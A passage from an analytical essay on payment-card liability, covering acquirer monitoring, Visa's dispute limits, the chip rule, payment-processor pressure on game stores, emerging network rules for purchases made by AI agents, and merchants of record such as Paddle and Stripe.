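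The reserve also helps with the judgment-proof problem, because it gives a merchant with few assets something to lose. Charging riskier merchants higher fees partly serves the same purpose. McCoy and colleagues found that a low-risk shop might pay its acquirer less than 2% of its sales, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more.

Visa requires every acquirer to decide in advance which kinds of merchant it will accept, restrict or refuse, and to have its board or an executive committee approve the policy. The acquirer must have a written contract with each merchant that lets the acquirer stop the merchant from taking Visa cards and recognises Visa's own right to restrict or end the arrangement. When an acquirer ends a contract for cause, it puts the merchant on a shared list of terminated merchants. Mastercard has a similar list, called MATCH. Other acquirers check these lists before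 they take on a merchant, so a merchant on either list will struggle to find another acquirer.

An acquirer therefore has good reason to avoid merchants that might go bankrupt, but much less reason to worry about a solvent merchant that treats its customers badly. That merchant pays for its own chargebacks, and the acquirer earns a fee on every sale. In terms of the monitoring condition, the acquirer's retained share is close to zero until the merchant fails. The networks make up for this with fines that apply even if the merchant can pay.

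### Visa's and Mastercard's limits

Since June 2025, Visa has combined its limits on fraud and disputes in the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. Visa (2025) calculates one ratio each month for remote payments:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

| | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer "above standard" | 0.5% to 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
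| Merchant "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

The merchant limit fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region on 1 April 2026. In those regions, it applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. Latin America and the Caribbean had the 1.5% limit from the start. In Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the limit is still 2.2%, with a minimum of 150 such records and $75,000.

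The fee amounts come from the payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, and PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) gives the same amounts for acquirers. According to Checkout.com, the $8 fee applies to an acquirer's merchants with a ratio of at least 0.5% when the acquirer is "excessive". A merchant or acquirer gets a grace period the first time it breaches a limit in twelve months.

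An acquirer's limit is much lower than a merchant's, so an acquirer can exceed its limit even if all its merchants stay within theirs. If every merchant had a ratio of 1.4%, the acquirer would be at twice the level that Visa calls excessive for an acquirer. It has to offset each merchant that has a high ratio with several that have low ratios, or drop that merchant.

The ratio is a rough measure of harm, because a $5 dispute counts as much as a $5,000 one and a single stolen-card payment can count twice. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 payments a month, of which 700 are made with stolen card details and 150 lead to other disputes. If the issuers report each stolen-card payment as fraud and also charge it back, the shop has 1,550 records and a ratio of 1.55%, although only 0.85% of its payments were fraudulent or disputed. It faces fees of $12,400 for the month.

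A shop with 10,000 payments a month could have 1,000 of them disputed and still be under the minimum of 1,500, although its disputes would raise its acquirer's ratio. Mastercard's Excessive Chargeback Program reaches smaller merchants. It applies from 100 chargebacks a month if they also amount to at least 1.5% of the merchant's payments, according to the accounting site Beancount's *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again*.

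Merchants can also lower their chargeback ratio without improving their products. Visa leaves out of this ratio any dispute that a merchant settles through an approved early-refund service. These refunds help customers who complain, but not those who don't notice a problem. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that companies selling fake anti-virus software adjusted their refunds to keep their chargebacks below the networks' limits.

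The information also comes late. A cardholder may not notice a bad payment until the monthly statement, and the bank may hear about it weeks after that. Dhama (2026), who works at Mastercard, argues in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks* that this kind of delayed and incomplete feedback, more than any weakness in the software, explains why fraud detection has improved only slowly. Feedback is especially hard to get on payments the bank declines, because no chargeback can follow and the bank doesn't learn whether the payment was legitimate.

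### Cutting off sellers of counterfeit goods

McCoy and colleagues tested whether control over card payments can stop a harmful business. They studied 40 networks of websites, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, which paid spammers and other advertisers to bring in customers. Over two years the researchers tried to place 676 orders and succeeded with 429. The banks that issued their cards told them which acquirer handled each payment.

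An earlier study by the same group found that only three acquirers handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised by spam. A seller could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but if it lost its acquirer, it might need weeks to find a new one and could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in reserves.

From November 2011, owners of the copied brands began making test purchases of their own and reporting the sellers to the card networks. The networks identified each seller's acquirer and told it to act or face fines. The researchers obtained data on about 170 of these complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days. The researchers then looked at what happened when they next tried to buy from a seller that had stopped using its old account.

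| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly forced drug sellers to change banks. These sellers were no more likely to stop selling than drug sellers who had lost an account for other reasons. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but this is based on only 16 accounts, six of which were not replaced. Messages from the sellers are consistent with this. One wrote on a Russian-speaking forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in counterfeit software. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because the complainant pursued every seller and every new account, so no bank could expect to keep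 such a customer for long.

At the start of the study, nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business. After Visa singled out those codes as high-risk, the surviving sellers began to disguise themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months about 70% of drug payments had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, so that the brand's owner had no grounds to complain.

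Some drug sellers also began asking customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers. This drove away real customers too. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

The acquiring banks had not stopped sales of copied software on their own, even though they were liable for chargebacks. Someone who knowingly buys cheap copied software and receives it has little reason to dispute the payment, and the bank may be earning 10% of the sale. The banks acted when outsiders supplied evidence against particular accounts and the card networks threatened to fine the banks. So liability may give an intermediary little reason to prevent harms that never lead to claims, unless someone else looks for those harms.

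### The 2015 chip rule

In 2011 and 2012 the American card networks announced a change in who would pay for counterfeit card fraud. At the time, the issuer normally bore the loss when someone used a copied card in a shop, provided the merchant had followed the rules. The Kansas City Fed explains that from 1 October 2015 the merchant would pay if the card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal to read it. If both the issuer and the merchant had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer would still pay.

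This rule makes each side pay if it doesn't take one precaution that anybody can verify, much like the safety device in Shavell's nuclear plant example. It doesn't require one company to monitor another. Merchants responded quickly, and chip payments rose from 3% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 27% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018).

In the same year, in-person fraud fell by 23%, from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, while remote fraud rose by 21%, from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. The Federal Reserve found that the overall rate of card fraud was nearly flat. Counterfeit cards accounted for the most fraud by value in 2015, but by 2016 criminals were stealing more by using card numbers without the card.

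Many criminals seem to have moved online, where chips don't prevent fraud. But these figures compare only two years and have no control group, so they can't show how much of the increase in remote fraud the chip rule caused. Remote fraud might have grown anyway, in which case total fraud would have been higher without the chips.

The rule also moved losses from banks to merchants. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018; EMV is the chip standard) explains that card networks made merchants liable through the chargeback process. Its results suggest that merchants then bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses.

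### Does the loss fall on the right company?

Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, argues that card networks' rules often put losses on the wrong party. A network has too many cardholders, merchants and banks for them all to bargain with each other. If they could, Levitin argues, they would agree that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it, because that would leave more money for all of them. In practice, he argues, the most powerful party writes the rules and places the loss on whoever is least able to leave when costs rise, even if those bearing the loss can do little to prevent the fraud. He points out that almost identical payment systems have different liability rules in different countries, so the rules can't all be the best possible.

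Levitin wants regulators to coordinate card security through a body that represents everyone involved, and to challenge the networks' restrictions on how merchants price card payments. If shops could charge customers more for using cards that are more expensive to accept, the people choosing those cards would see the cost of fraud. Levitin also defends the legal caps on what consumers pay for unauthorised transactions.

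Other lawyers have more faith in private rules. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that no single party is likely to be the cheapest one to prevent card fraud, since prevention depends on many companies working together. It also argues that an outside public body is unlikely to design a better strategy than the companies can. Cooper and Zywicki defend the chip rule as an efficient response to more capable criminals. They also point out that the aim should not be zero fraud, because the precautions needed would cost consumers more than the fraud does.

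Levitin's criticism fits online fraud better than it fits counterfeit cards. Under the chip rule, a merchant could avoid the loss by buying a terminal. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan note that issuers can charge fraud back more easily online because merchants find it harder to check who is paying. So the merchant is more likely to bear the loss where it is less able to prevent the fraud, even though the issuer approved the payment and knows the cardholder's habits. Merchants can generally shift liability for fraud to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, a system that checks the cardholder's identity during an online purchase, but the extra step can drive away honest customers.

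A merchant would be in a similar position if a customer's AI agent ordered the wrong thing and the issuer treated the order as unauthorised. The merchant would lose the money even though it could not have seen or corrected the agent's mistake. This is one reason the networks have begun to write separate rules for agents.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 two online game stores removed or hid large numbers of adult games under pressure from payment companies. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing payments for stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Steam, the largest store for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or of their card networks and banks, and removed a number of games. The smaller store itch.io hid all its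 adult games from search while it reviewed them, including free games and games with no sexual violence.

Many developers and players blamed the card networks. Mastercard replied on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores. It said "we allow all lawful purchases on our network", and that it requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Visa said it makes no moral judgements about legal purchases and cannot see which goods a customer is buying. It also said it asks for stronger safeguards from banks whose merchants face a higher risk of illegal activity.

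Valve, which runs Steam, gave a different account. It said Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with the payment processors and their acquiring banks instead. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell only legal games. According to Valve, the processors rejected this and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand.

Both accounts can be true, because a network can get a game removed without naming it. Mastercard's rule covers legal sales that Mastercard thinks would harm its reputation. Visa's 2024 guide similarly requires acquirers to have the right to cut off a merchant for any activity that may harm the "goodwill" of its payment system. An acquirer can't predict how a network will apply such a rule. It earns very little from any one game but could face a fine, or lose its right to process cards, if it guesses wrong. It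 therefore does better to refuse anything doubtful, like the card issuer that blocks a useful purchase to avoid an $8 loss.

The acquirer's main means of control is also crude, because it can cut off a whole store but can't remove a single game. Valve said that in early July an acquiring bank used by PayPal had stopped handling all Steam purchases in certain currencies. A store that faces losing all its card sales will remove far more games than anyone complained about, especially if it is small and can't check thousands of them quickly.

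The networks had a legitimate concern, since some of the content may have been illegal in some of the countries where the stores sold it. But much of what itch.io hid was legal, and about a week later it began restoring free adult games to its search results. The developers of those games had lost their audience because of card payment rules, even though playing the games involved no card payment.

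## Card network rules for purchases made by AI agents

In April 2026, Visa's new rules made cardholders responsible for their AI agents' purchases, including mistaken ones, while American Express promised to cover some agents' mistakes itself.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin for companies in this business, has an example that tests both positions. An agent books a connecting flight that fits all of the user's instructions but leaves the passenger only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. Suppose the ticket cost $700 and the airline will neither refund nor change it. The ticket is useless, even though nobody stole a card, the agent stayed within its budget, and the airline is willing to fly the passenger as agreed.

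### Why a bad purchase can be an authorised one

American consumers have different rights depending on whether they use a debit or credit card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority. Goodwin explains that the law presumes a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials has authorised the agent's payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer meant. A $700 purchase would therefore be presumed authorised even if the user had told the agent to spend at most $500, although the agent would seem to lack authority under the definition alone. This presumption makes some sense when a person lends a debit card to a relative, because the bank can't know what they agreed. The consumer can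 tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission, but that only helps with later payments.

FBT Gibbons, another law firm, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Even this purchase may count as authorised under Regulation E. The traveller with the useless ticket has a weaker case, since the agent didn't break any instructions.

Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives other people good reason to believe the agent may act for the cardholder. An airline has good reason to believe this when it receives valid payment details from an agent the cardholder set up, so Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

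The traveller could also reject the ticket before departure, using a credit card holder's right to refuse a purchase that is not as agreed. The airline would answer that it is providing the flight it sold. It could add that the regulation also recognises acceptance by a consumer's "designee", which might include the agent. The traveller would probably lose, but disputes are easy to file, and Goodwin expects some consumers who merely regret a purchase to claim a failure of delivery. When they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss, as with other chargebacks.

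Businesses have less protection. State law lets a bank and its customer agree in advance on a security procedure for wires and commercial payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose AI agent wires money to the wrong supplier would therefore be unlikely to recover it from the bank.

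Regulators have not dealt with agents' mistakes directly. In August 2025 the CFPB began to reconsider who may access financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether that representative should have a legal duty to act in the consumer's interest. FBT Gibbons points out that this wouldn't settle who pays when an agent follows its settings but not the consumer's real wishes. In November 2026 Wells Fargo told customers that they were responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

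### Visa's rule

Card networks had a practical reason to write new rules, because an AI agent's purchase may not fit either of their existing payment categories, as FBT Gibbons explains. The networks divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those a merchant starts later with the cardholder's permission, such as a monthly subscription. If an agent waits three weeks for a price to fall, the cardholder may be asleep when it buys, and may never have dealt with the shop before.

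3-D Secure, the usual identity check, can also fail when an agent makes the purchase. It checks for signs of a human shopper, such as typing patterns. An agent running in a data centre shows none of these, so the system may require a code sent by text message, which the agent can't receive. A merchant that skips the check to avoid losing the sale takes on the fraud risk.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for purchases by AI agents to 18 April. The framework applies to "agentic payment providers", the companies that let users pay through agents. According to Goodwin, their main duties are to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, keep purchases within the user's limits, preserve transaction records, and use a token, which is a substitute card number that Visa's system issues for the purpose.

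TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, quotes Visa's liability clause, which makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". According to Visa, its rulebook governs the banks and other financial institutions in its system, so the clause doesn't bind cardholders directly. It applies to them through their agreements with banks and providers, and TinyFish reports that Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge responsibility. A private rule also cannot remove a cardholder's right under Regulation Z to dispute a charge.

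Suppose an agent with a limit of $700 buys a $950 ticket. Visa may fine the provider for failing in its duty to enforce the limit, but the fine does not repay the traveller, who would have to bring a claim against the provider for breach of contract. Goodwin confirms that Visa's rules do not rule out such claims, but the provider's own terms may cap them or make the user responsible for purchases, as OpenAI's terms for its Dots agents do.

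Evidence about a purchase might be deleted before the buyer disputes it. TinyFish reports that Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days. If that period runs from the purchase, a provider could delete the confirmation for a July trip booked in January two months before the traveller misses a connection. The confirmation also shows only what the agent bought. TinyFish notes that Visa does not require a record of how the agent interpreted its instructions or why it chose one flight over another.

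Providers also have no formal part in disputes over who should pay for an agent's mistake, although they know the most about what went wrong. TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* reports that, under Visa's public rules, a provider supplies the token and the instruction but has no role in authorising or settling the payment. TinyFish found no category for agents' mistakes in either Visa's or Mastercard's published dispute guides.

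There is a reasonable case for Visa's choice. The cardholder, not the merchant, picked the agent and wrote the instructions. Cardholders who expect to pay also have a reason to set low limits and stop using error-prone agents. But a traveller can't inspect an agent's software and will rarely book enough flights to learn how often it makes mistakes.

Visa's zero-liability guarantee protects cardholders from unauthorised charges. *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), by Evidora, which sells dispute services to merchants, reports that it applies to purchases started by AI agents. The guarantee should therefore help someone whose agent a thief has taken over. It doesn't help with the flight, because Visa's clause makes the agent's purchase the cardholder's own. Visa has written that payments made without a human present still need new "liability frameworks".

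### The American Express promise

On 14 April 2026 American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. At the same time it released a developer kit, a set of technical specifications that let agents pay with its cards.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms, which cover US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered with the company, use its kit, and send it the "purchase intent", a statement of what the cardholder wants, approved by the cardholder. An error is eligible if the purchase doesn't match that statement. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, if possible.

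American Express would then refund the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. This could make the promise more generous than a chargeback.

The main exclusion is for instructions that nobody can check, so a claim may fail if the cardholder asked for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" gift. American Express can also reject fraudulent claims and change the terms at any time.

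American Express has probably not paid any claims under this promise yet. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, told This Week in Fintech that "we launched Agent Purchase Protection". But in its terms as of May 2026, the company said it would offer the protection "in the future" and that full terms would follow. Only purchases made by registered agents qualify, and the specifications for registering agents were still unfinished. American Express first integrated the kit in November, with OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Cardholders therefore almost certainly had nothing to claim for before then.

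American Express would fund the protection itself. Gebb said "we're taking on that risk to catalyze the ecosystem", meaning that the company hopes to persuade people to start shopping with agents. He mentioned no contribution from merchants or agent providers, although a merchant that accepts a return bears its cost. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it acts as issuer, network and acquirer, so it has its own cardholders to please and earns money at each stage of the payment. Visa issues no cards, but a bank that does issue Visa cards could presumably make a similar promise to its customers.

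Gebb also said that if an agent accidentally overspent its budget, American Express would approve the payment and refund the cardholder afterwards. This is a strange choice, because the company knows the budget and could decline the payment. It may think that annoying customers with declined purchases would be worse than paying their claims. The refund would move the loss to American Express without preventing it.

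### ChatGPT Wallet and Mastercard Agent Pay

OpenAI avoids much of the problem by asking the user to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, works with Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards. Before the agent pays, the user sees the items, the total and the selected card, and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. Newsroom America reports that this creates a record of the purchase the user authorised. The agent pays with a token and has no access to the real card number.

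OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that users keep their cards' existing protections for eligible disputes, meaning disputes with the seller, for example over a defective item. The seller also remains responsible for returns and customer service. This does little for the traveller, who has no complaint against the airline and personally approved the flight.

Approval gives the user a chance to catch the mistake. Someone who looks closely at the itinerary may notice the one-hour connection, though many people will approve the purchase if the screen shows the right city and price. The safeguard may also be temporary, because OpenAI intends to let users delegate more over time, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Visa's liability clause will matter much more when nobody approves the individual purchase.

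Mastercard has gone about as far as Visa in identifying agents but has published less about who pays. According to CardRates, its Agent Pay programme registers and verifies agents before they can use the network, and gives them tokens that let Mastercard trace their purchases. But when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks' rules in spring 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, so a bank handling a dispute over an agent's purchase would have to apply the rules for stored cards, identity checks and ordinary disputes.

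Fraud is the easier case on both networks. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* explains that the issuer generally bears the fraud risk if the agent has identified itself properly and has a valid token. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and wants a liability system that burdens them less, but it acknowledges that no special liability shift for agents exists yet.

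### Who pays for the useless ticket

The table compares the original example with a variation in which the traveller asked for at least two hours between flights and the agent ignored the request. In both cases, the airline did what it agreed to do.

| How the agent pays | No instruction broken | Two-hour connection requested | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card, under Regulation E | Traveller | Traveller | Whether the traveller gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it |
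| Credit card, under Regulation Z | Probably the traveller | Probably the traveller | What the airline agreed to sell |
| Visa card, through a registered provider | Traveller | Traveller | The instruction and the order confirmation |
| American Express card, with the protection in force | Traveller | American Express | The purchase intent the traveller approved |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Traveller | Probably the traveller | The traveller's approval of the purchase |

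Mastercard has no public rule of its own for agents, so the answer for Mastercard depends on the first two rows. In any of these cases, the traveller could also bring a contract claim against the agent provider, but the claim would be much stronger if the agent had ignored an instruction.

Even American Express does not promise to pay in Goodwin's original example. The flight matches the purchase intent, and the company might reject "a sensible connection" as too subjective even if the traveller had given that instruction. The promise covers agents that disobey clear instructions, but much of what people want from an agent is sensible judgement about things they forgot to mention.

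A traveller who uses an American Express card in ChatGPT Wallet might have less protection than the table suggests. If the purchase intent American Express receives is only the final approval screen, the agent's purchase will nearly always match it, even if the agent ignored the traveller's original request. The result would be different if American Express also received that request.

American Express may not be able to see the details of a flight that an agent books. Merchants can choose whether to share the contents of the shopping cart, Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026). If the airline doesn't share them, American Express might see a $700 payment and a request for a two-hour connection, but not the length of the connection the agent booked. It would have to ask the traveller or the airline.

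### What a signed instruction proves

Several companies are trying to settle these disputes with digital signatures. The user's device combines an instruction with a secret key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes even one character of the instruction afterwards, the check fails.

According to FBT Gibbons, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed documents. An Intent Mandate records what the user asked for, such as a flight to Denver in May for under $700, and a Cart Mandate records the particular purchase. Together they make it hard for an attacker to alter the instruction on its way to the shop, or for a user to deny having given it.

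Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for merchants, who otherwise struggle to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. It shows the merchant that Visa's network has approved the agent and that the payment details are genuine, and it identifies the customer the agent represents. If the agent tries to exceed the customer's limits, the protocol can reject the payment before the bank approves it. Visa has begun using signed approvals in live sales. Visa says that each agent purchase in its European programme was linked to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

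The useless ticket would pass all of these checks, because the traveller's signature would be valid, the agent would be genuine, and the price would be under the limit. A signature proves who gave an instruction and what it said, and software can use the signed limits to block a payment that exceeds them. But a signature can't show whether the agent chose well within those limits. An attacker could plant false reviews that persuade the agent to buy a poor $690 ticket, and every signature would still be valid.

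A signed instruction can also contain a mistake. Gebb expects agents to summarise what users tell them, repeat the summary back and send it to American Express. Suppose the traveller types "I need time to get through customs" and the agent's summary mentions only the date, destination and price. If the traveller approves the summary without noticing the omission, the agent's misunderstanding would become the official record of what they wanted, and the signature would help the agent provider more than the traveller.

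Having agents ask customers better questions might prevent more of these mistakes than better signatures would. Visa (2026) published a benchmark in November in which 22 AI models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. The simulated customers left some of their needs unsaid, so the models had to ask about them, and had to decline to buy if nothing suitable was on offer. The models failed 42.8% of the runs and still made a purchase in 54% of those failures, or nearly one run in four overall. Some of these purchases may have been suitable by luck, since a model also failed if it had not asked enough to justify its choice.

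The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs on average, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. In one case, asking about customs would have saved a traveller $700. The models were also inconsistent. They passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so a user can't safely assume from one good purchase that the next will be good.

### Who has a reason to watch the agent

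The agent provider can see the most, including the conversation, the searches and the options the agent rejected, and it can change the software. Possible penalties under Visa's rule give it a reason to verify identities and enforce limits. But under that rule it loses little directly when its agent books a bad flight within the limits. The main risk is to its reputation, which is a weak incentive when customers can't judge agents well.

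At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This would put the loss on the company best able to prevent it, but it would not cover Goodwin's flight, because the agent did not exceed its instructions.

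Issuers can monitor an agent's payments more easily than its decisions. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, Visa marks agents' purchases with separate identifiers so that banks can apply different risk checks to them. These identifiers should help an issuer notice when a thief has taken over an agent, in which case the issuer's own money is at stake, but not when an agent has booked a flight with a bad connection. If the cardholder has to pay for mistakes of the second kind, the issuer has little reason to collect the information it would need to spot them.

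Merchants can lose money on disputed purchases, but they see only the end of the agent's work. According to Goodwin, large merchants can make agent platforms cover the cost by contract, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers have banned agents altogether, which protects those businesses but also turns away careful agents.

Visa benefits when agents work well, because people who distrust them will buy less through them. It also has considerable power, because a company needs its approval to move software from testing to live payments. But that process checks whether the software meets Visa's requirements for connecting to its payment system, not whether an agent shops sensibly. Visa calls the shopping benchmark complementary research, and its announcement does not make a good score a condition of registration. Visa could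 add that condition, but it would lose transaction fees from every agent it excluded and save nothing on claims, because it doesn't pay them.

American Express would have the strongest reason to watch agents if its promise took full effect, because it would pay for many small mistakes by the same agent. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a year on its cards, and one in 500 leads to a $100 claim. Each cardholder faces an expected loss of only 20 cents per purchase, but American Express faces $200,000 a year. Spending $50,000 on tests that halved the number of errors would reduce the cost of claims by $100,000.

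The company could also drop an agent with too many claims without affecting the others, because its single-use tokens identify the agent behind each payment. This is much more precise than an acquirer's power to cut off a whole store. Gebb said the company would need to track what agents do, and expects the track records of different types of agent to become common knowledge in the industry.

The promise of a refund could also give cardholders less reason to check purchases or abandon a careless agent, which would give the agent's provider less reason to improve it. The exclusion for vague requests should encourage clearer instructions, but it won't encourage a provider to fix its software. To do that, American Express would need to charge providers for their agents' errors or credibly threaten to remove them, and it has published no such charge.

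### Paying without a card

All of these controls depend on the agent using a card. An agent can instead pay a website directly in stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar. The website replies to the agent's request with a demand for payment, the agent signs a transfer, and the sale goes through without a human.

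The payment is final almost at once. FBT Gibbons explains that x402 gives nobody a right to reverse it, so the traveller couldn't file a dispute over the ticket. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but usually do so only when courts or law enforcement ask. The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, covers issuers' reserves and redemptions but creates no equivalent of Regulation E's dispute process.

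Some merchants will find stablecoin payments attractive because customers can't reverse them through chargebacks, which also makes them riskier for customers. A shop that loses 1% of its sales to chargebacks could offer a 1% discount for stablecoins and be no worse off. An agent told to find the lowest price might accept the discount without considering the protection its user would lose. Stricter card rules could therefore shift some purchases to a system with less supervision, especially if merchants have to pay for agents' mistakes.

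Gebb said that American Express is part of x402, so card companies aren't only competing with the system. They may eventually protect x402 payments too. For now, the user's best safeguard is to keep a small balance in the agent's wallet. An agent with $20 of stablecoins can waste at most $20, but it also can't buy the $700 ticket.

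## Merchants of record

A merchant of record is the company that is legally the seller in a transaction, even if another company made the product. It answers to customers for refunds, to governments for sales tax, and to banks for chargebacks. Software developers use merchants of record mainly because selling abroad involves a lot of tax paperwork. The arrangement looks promising for AI agents too, because a merchant of record openly accepts responsibility for what it sells and can refuse to sell a bad product.

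### Selling someone else's software

Suppose a developer sells a photo editor for $100, before tax, through Paddle, a British merchant of record. The customer buys the editor from Paddle but gets the licence from the developer, according to Paddle's terms for buyers (Paddle, 2022). Under its current agreement with developers, Paddle handles the sales tax, keeps 5% of the price plus 50 cents, and pays the developer the remaining $94.50 by the 15th of the following month (Paddle, 2025). Paddle also handles refunds, while the developer provides technical support.

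**Payment facilitators** and **marketplaces** do similar work without becoming the seller. A payment facilitator lets many small businesses take cards through its own account, but each business remains the seller and pays for the disputes it loses, according to Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. payment facilitator*. Visa defines a marketplace as a company that brings shoppers and retailers together on a website or app, handles their payments and refunds, and settles disputes between them.

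The card networks require payment facilitators to screen and monitor the businesses they serve. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *The FTC Gives the Merchant of Record Model a Paddling* that a merchant of record doesn't have this duty, because a merchant isn't supposed to have other merchants behind it. A merchant of record therefore has a lighter duty to supervise than a payment facilitator, even though it accepts more responsibility to customers.

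Visa tries to stop companies from calling themselves merchants just to avoid supervision. It considers whether a company records the whole sale as its own revenue, handles returns, and owns the goods. Owning them only for a moment during the sale doesn't count. Mastercard seems more willing to accept merchants of record, and recently wrote rules for "Platform Merchants" that host other sellers.

### What Paddle and Stripe can stop

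Paddle asks developers about their finances, owners and products. It can demand changes to a developer's website and refuse any product outside its "risk tolerance". If a product has too many refunds or chargebacks, Paddle can stop selling it, stop taking one kind of payment for it, or send its customers extra emails.

In serious cases, Paddle can end the contract immediately and withhold the developer's unpaid earnings to cover later refunds. It must release the remainder after six months or when the last customer's subscription runs out, whichever is later.

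Stripe, a large payment company, has a similar service called Managed Payments, which it added to its standard checkout tools in April (Stripe, 2026). Customers see each purchase as "Sold through Link", the name of Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe's *How Managed Payments works* warns that Stripe might refund a customer without the developer's approval if the developer doesn't answer a question about the customer's problem within 48 hours. This helps customers whose developer has stopped replying.

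Stripe's Managed Payments covers only automated digital products. Stripe's *Managed Payments eligibility* excludes physical goods, consulting and tech support, but includes access to AI tools. A human consultant therefore can't sell advice through the service, but a company whose AI agent gives the same advice without human help apparently can. Paddle is stricter about some AI products. It bans tools that mainly generate images, imitate voices or make deepfakes, according to *Payment platform restrictions for AI apps* by Freemius, a competitor of Paddle.

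These rules depend on what an AI product is for, so a careless coding agent would pass them as easily as a careful one. In its agreement with developers, Paddle also promises not to reverse-engineer their software or give outsiders the results of any benchmark tests without permission. If Paddle tested two coding agents and one of them deleted databases, it could stop selling that agent, but it would need the developer's consent to publish the result.

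### How much of a loss Paddle keeps

If the customer who bought the $100 photo editor wins a chargeback, Paddle can recover the $100 from the developer, plus its expenses and a fee of up to $20. It can take this money from the developer's earnings without notice, and the developer must pay any shortfall. The developer also indemnifies Paddle against disputes about the product. Paddle's retained share is therefore zero as long as the developer can pay, and the fee might leave Paddle with a small profit.

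Paddle can lose much more if a developer goes bankrupt. Suppose a developer sells 100 annual subscriptions a month at $100 each, and fails after a year. Its customers have paid $120,000 and on average have half their subscription left, so refunding all the unused months would cost $60,000. If Paddle held only the last month's earnings of $9,450, it would lose $50,550, or 84% of the refunds. It would have to sell more than $900,000 of other software to earn that much in fees. This is close to the worst case, since some customers wouldn't ask for a refund and Paddle might see trouble coming and hold back more money.

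Like an acquirer, Paddle therefore has more reason to avoid developers that might fail than solvent ones that treat customers badly.

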